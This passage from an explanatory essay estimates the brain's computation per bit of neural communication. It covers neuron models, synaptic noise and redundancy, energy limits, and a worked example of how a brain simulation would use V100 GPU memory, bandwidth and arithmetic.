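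A less exotic result in the thesis bears more directly on computation per bit. An axon often makes several contacts with the same neuron at different points on its dendrites, and contacts farther from the cell body deliver slower, more spread-out pulses. When Beniaguev and his colleagues added both features to a simple neuron model, it could learn, with a simple rule, to fire at precise times in response to particular input patterns. The neuron receives each spike as several different signals, although the axon carries no more information.

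On the other side, *Functional Connectome* describes an experiment by Moldwin and colleagues, who trained a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell with the learning rule for perceptrons, the simplest artificial neurons. The simulated cell did about as well as an ordinary perceptron. But training with this rule can only produce abilities that a perceptron can learn, so the cell might be able to do more.

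### Noise and redundancy

If much of what neurons do is redundant, the brain may do less useful work per bit than the counts above suggest.

Synapses are unreliable. According to a textbook that Carlsmith cites, the probability that a spike releases any transmitter varies from less than 0.1 to more than 0.9 between synapses. At the low end, more than nine spikes in ten have no immediate effect on the receiving neuron. This unreliability may not be a defect, because the brain can make a connection reliable by giving it more release sites, and some neuroscientists think the noise is useful. Simulating it takes little arithmetic. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano estimated that drawing a suitable random number for ten release sites would take about as much energy as one FLOP.

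Noise matters more because the brain may have to average it out across many neurons. Averaging over n independent neurons reduces random error by a factor of the square root of n, so making a signal ten times more precise takes 100 neurons. A digital computer doesn't need this averaging, so it could replace all 100 neurons with one number. Marblestone says that a large amount of neuroscience treats groups of neurons as redundant representations of a smaller number of variables.

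Recordings support this by showing that neurons in a network tend to vary together. Carlsmith cites Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), who estimate that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons has about ten independent dimensions.

Redundancy reduces both the useful bits and the useful FLOP, but it can reduce the FLOP much more. Suppose that each of 10,000 neurons in one group connects to all 10,000 in another. At one spike per second, the first group sends 12,500 bytes per second and causes 10^8 synaptic events, so at one FLOP per event the ratio is 8,000 FLOP per byte. Now suppose that ten variables describe each group's activity, and that the second group's variables are weighted sums of the first's. A program could update them 100 times per second with 100 weights. It would send 1,000 bytes and perform 20,000 FLOP per second, or 20 FLOP per byte. Traffic falls about twelvefold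 and arithmetic 5,000-fold, which puts the brain's ratio below the V100's.

This example makes assumptions that favour the sceptic. The relation between the groups may be far more complicated than a weighted sum. Laboratory animals also usually perform very simple tasks, as Carlsmith notes in another context. A network may use only ten dimensions because the task requires no more, and it could use a different ten for the next task.

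Counting parts can greatly overestimate a machine's computing power. A V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and allowed one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Dividing that by the chip's memory bandwidth, they would get 20 million FLOP per byte. The brain's apparently high ratio of computation to communication could be partly the same kind of error.

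Marblestone raises another possibility, that the brain needs all its neurons and synapses to learn, but that what it has learned could run on much less computing power. In that case, a count of synaptic events would reflect what the brain needs for learning but overstate what a trained machine needs.

### Few bits out

Several experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a neuron's limited output is evidence against elaborate computation inside it. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, a neuron takes in roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends out about 10. Whatever happens inside the neuron can affect the rest of the brain only by changing those 10 bits, so a rough approximation of the neuron might be enough.

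Carlsmith thinks this may be a good argument but isn't sure how it works. One way to make it more exact is to count the bits a model has to produce. Beniaguev's network had to predict the cell's voltage 1,000 times per second. Voltage has a resolution of six or seven bits, according to another textbook that Carlsmith cites, so the network had to produce some 6,000 bits per second, about 600 times what the axon carries. Most of that information never reaches another cell. A model that had to predict only the spikes, and only as precisely as other neurons can detect, could probably be smaller.

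But a short answer can still take a great deal of work to compute, as with Christiano's logical formula. Factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took the equivalent of around 900 years on a single 2.1 GHz processor core, or 6×10^19 cycles. A neuron receives 800 bits every 8 to 80 milliseconds.

A small number of output bits does not by itself limit computation, just as the slow rate of speech does not limit how much the whole brain can compute.

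But a neuron's energy supply and shape limit how much it can compute. The brain's 20 watts, shared among 10^11 neurons, give each about 2×10^9 molecules of ATP per second. If each molecule powered one processor cycle, a neuron would need about 950 years to factor RSA-240. Its shape matters because hard problems usually require repeatedly combining intermediate results. Marblestone finds it plausible that activity in one part of a dendritic tree can't quickly influence a distant part, which would rule out most of these combinations.

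The number of bits a neuron sends is therefore better evidence of how accurate a model of the neuron must be than of how much the neuron computes. The energy limit caps the computation only loosely. At ten ATP molecules per FLOP, it allows each neuron up to 2×10^8 FLOP/s, or 1.6×10^8 FLOP for each byte it sends.

### Brain models on chips

Researchers who simulate brains on ordinary hardware face this mismatch. Zanichelli and colleagues write that over the past two decades these researchers have moved from specialized CPU supercomputers to graphics processors, and that one such chip can now simulate an insect's entire nervous system. Large clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain. At that scale, memory and the links between chips limit the simulations before arithmetic does.

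A rough calculation for the V100 shows why. Take 10^11 neurons, each firing once per second and each with 1,000 synapses, and store one byte per synapse. The 10^14 bytes fill about 3,300 V100s, so each chip holds 3×10^7 neurons. Each chip then has the following work:

- **Sending spikes.** If the program places neurons on chips at random, the 1,000 targets of a spike lie on about 860 different chips. A message must name the neuron that fired, which takes five bytes among 10^11 neurons. Each chip sends 1.3×10^11 bytes per second and receives as many.
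- **Reading memory.** Fetching a one-byte weight for each synaptic event takes 3×10^10 bytes per second. A simple neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich keeps two numbers per neuron, and reading and writing them every millisecond in 16-bit form takes another 2.4×10^11.
- **Arithmetic.** The synaptic events take 3×10^10 FLOP/s at one FLOP each. Izhikevich's model takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 4×10^11 FLOP/s.

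| Resource | Used on each chip | Available on a V100 | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3×10^10 bytes | 3×10^10 bytes | 100% |
| Off-chip bandwidth | 2.6×10^11 bytes/s | 3×10^11 bytes/s | 86% |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.7×10^11 bytes/s | 10^12 bytes/s | 27% |
| Arithmetic | 4.2×10^11 FLOP/s | 10^14 FLOP/s | 0.4% |

A real program would also need more memory to store which neuron each synapse belongs to. A better program would send fewer messages by putting neighbouring neurons on the same chip. Neither change would make arithmetic the limiting factor.

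Across all the chips, the simulation performs 1.4×10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 11,000 FLOP for each byte that the simulated neurons send, but only 1.6 for each byte that passes between a chip and its memory. The ratios differ because the chips have to move weights and voltages that stay put in a real brain, and because they send each spike hundreds of times, whereas an axon branches at its far end. Applying the V100's ratio to the traffic between neurons would underestimate the arithmetic a hundredfold, and applying it to the memory traffic would overestimate it sixtyfold.

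The simulations that approach human scale use simplified neurons, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, so they may understate how much arithmetic brains need. The choice of neuron model determines which resource runs out first. With the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane and takes about 1.2×10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, arithmetic would rise from 0.4% of each V100's capacity to 36%. With Beniaguev's seven-layer network, it would rise to 6,000 times that capacity, so arithmetic would be the limit instead of memory.

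Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful model needs. They recommend settling the question in small animals first, by measuring the activity, wiring and molecular make-up of the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies. Researchers could then fit simple and complicated neuron models to the same nervous system and see whether the complicated models' extra arithmetic improves predictions. Even the worm *C. elegans* will take some work, because although it has only 302 neurons and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions when Carlsmith wrote in 2020.
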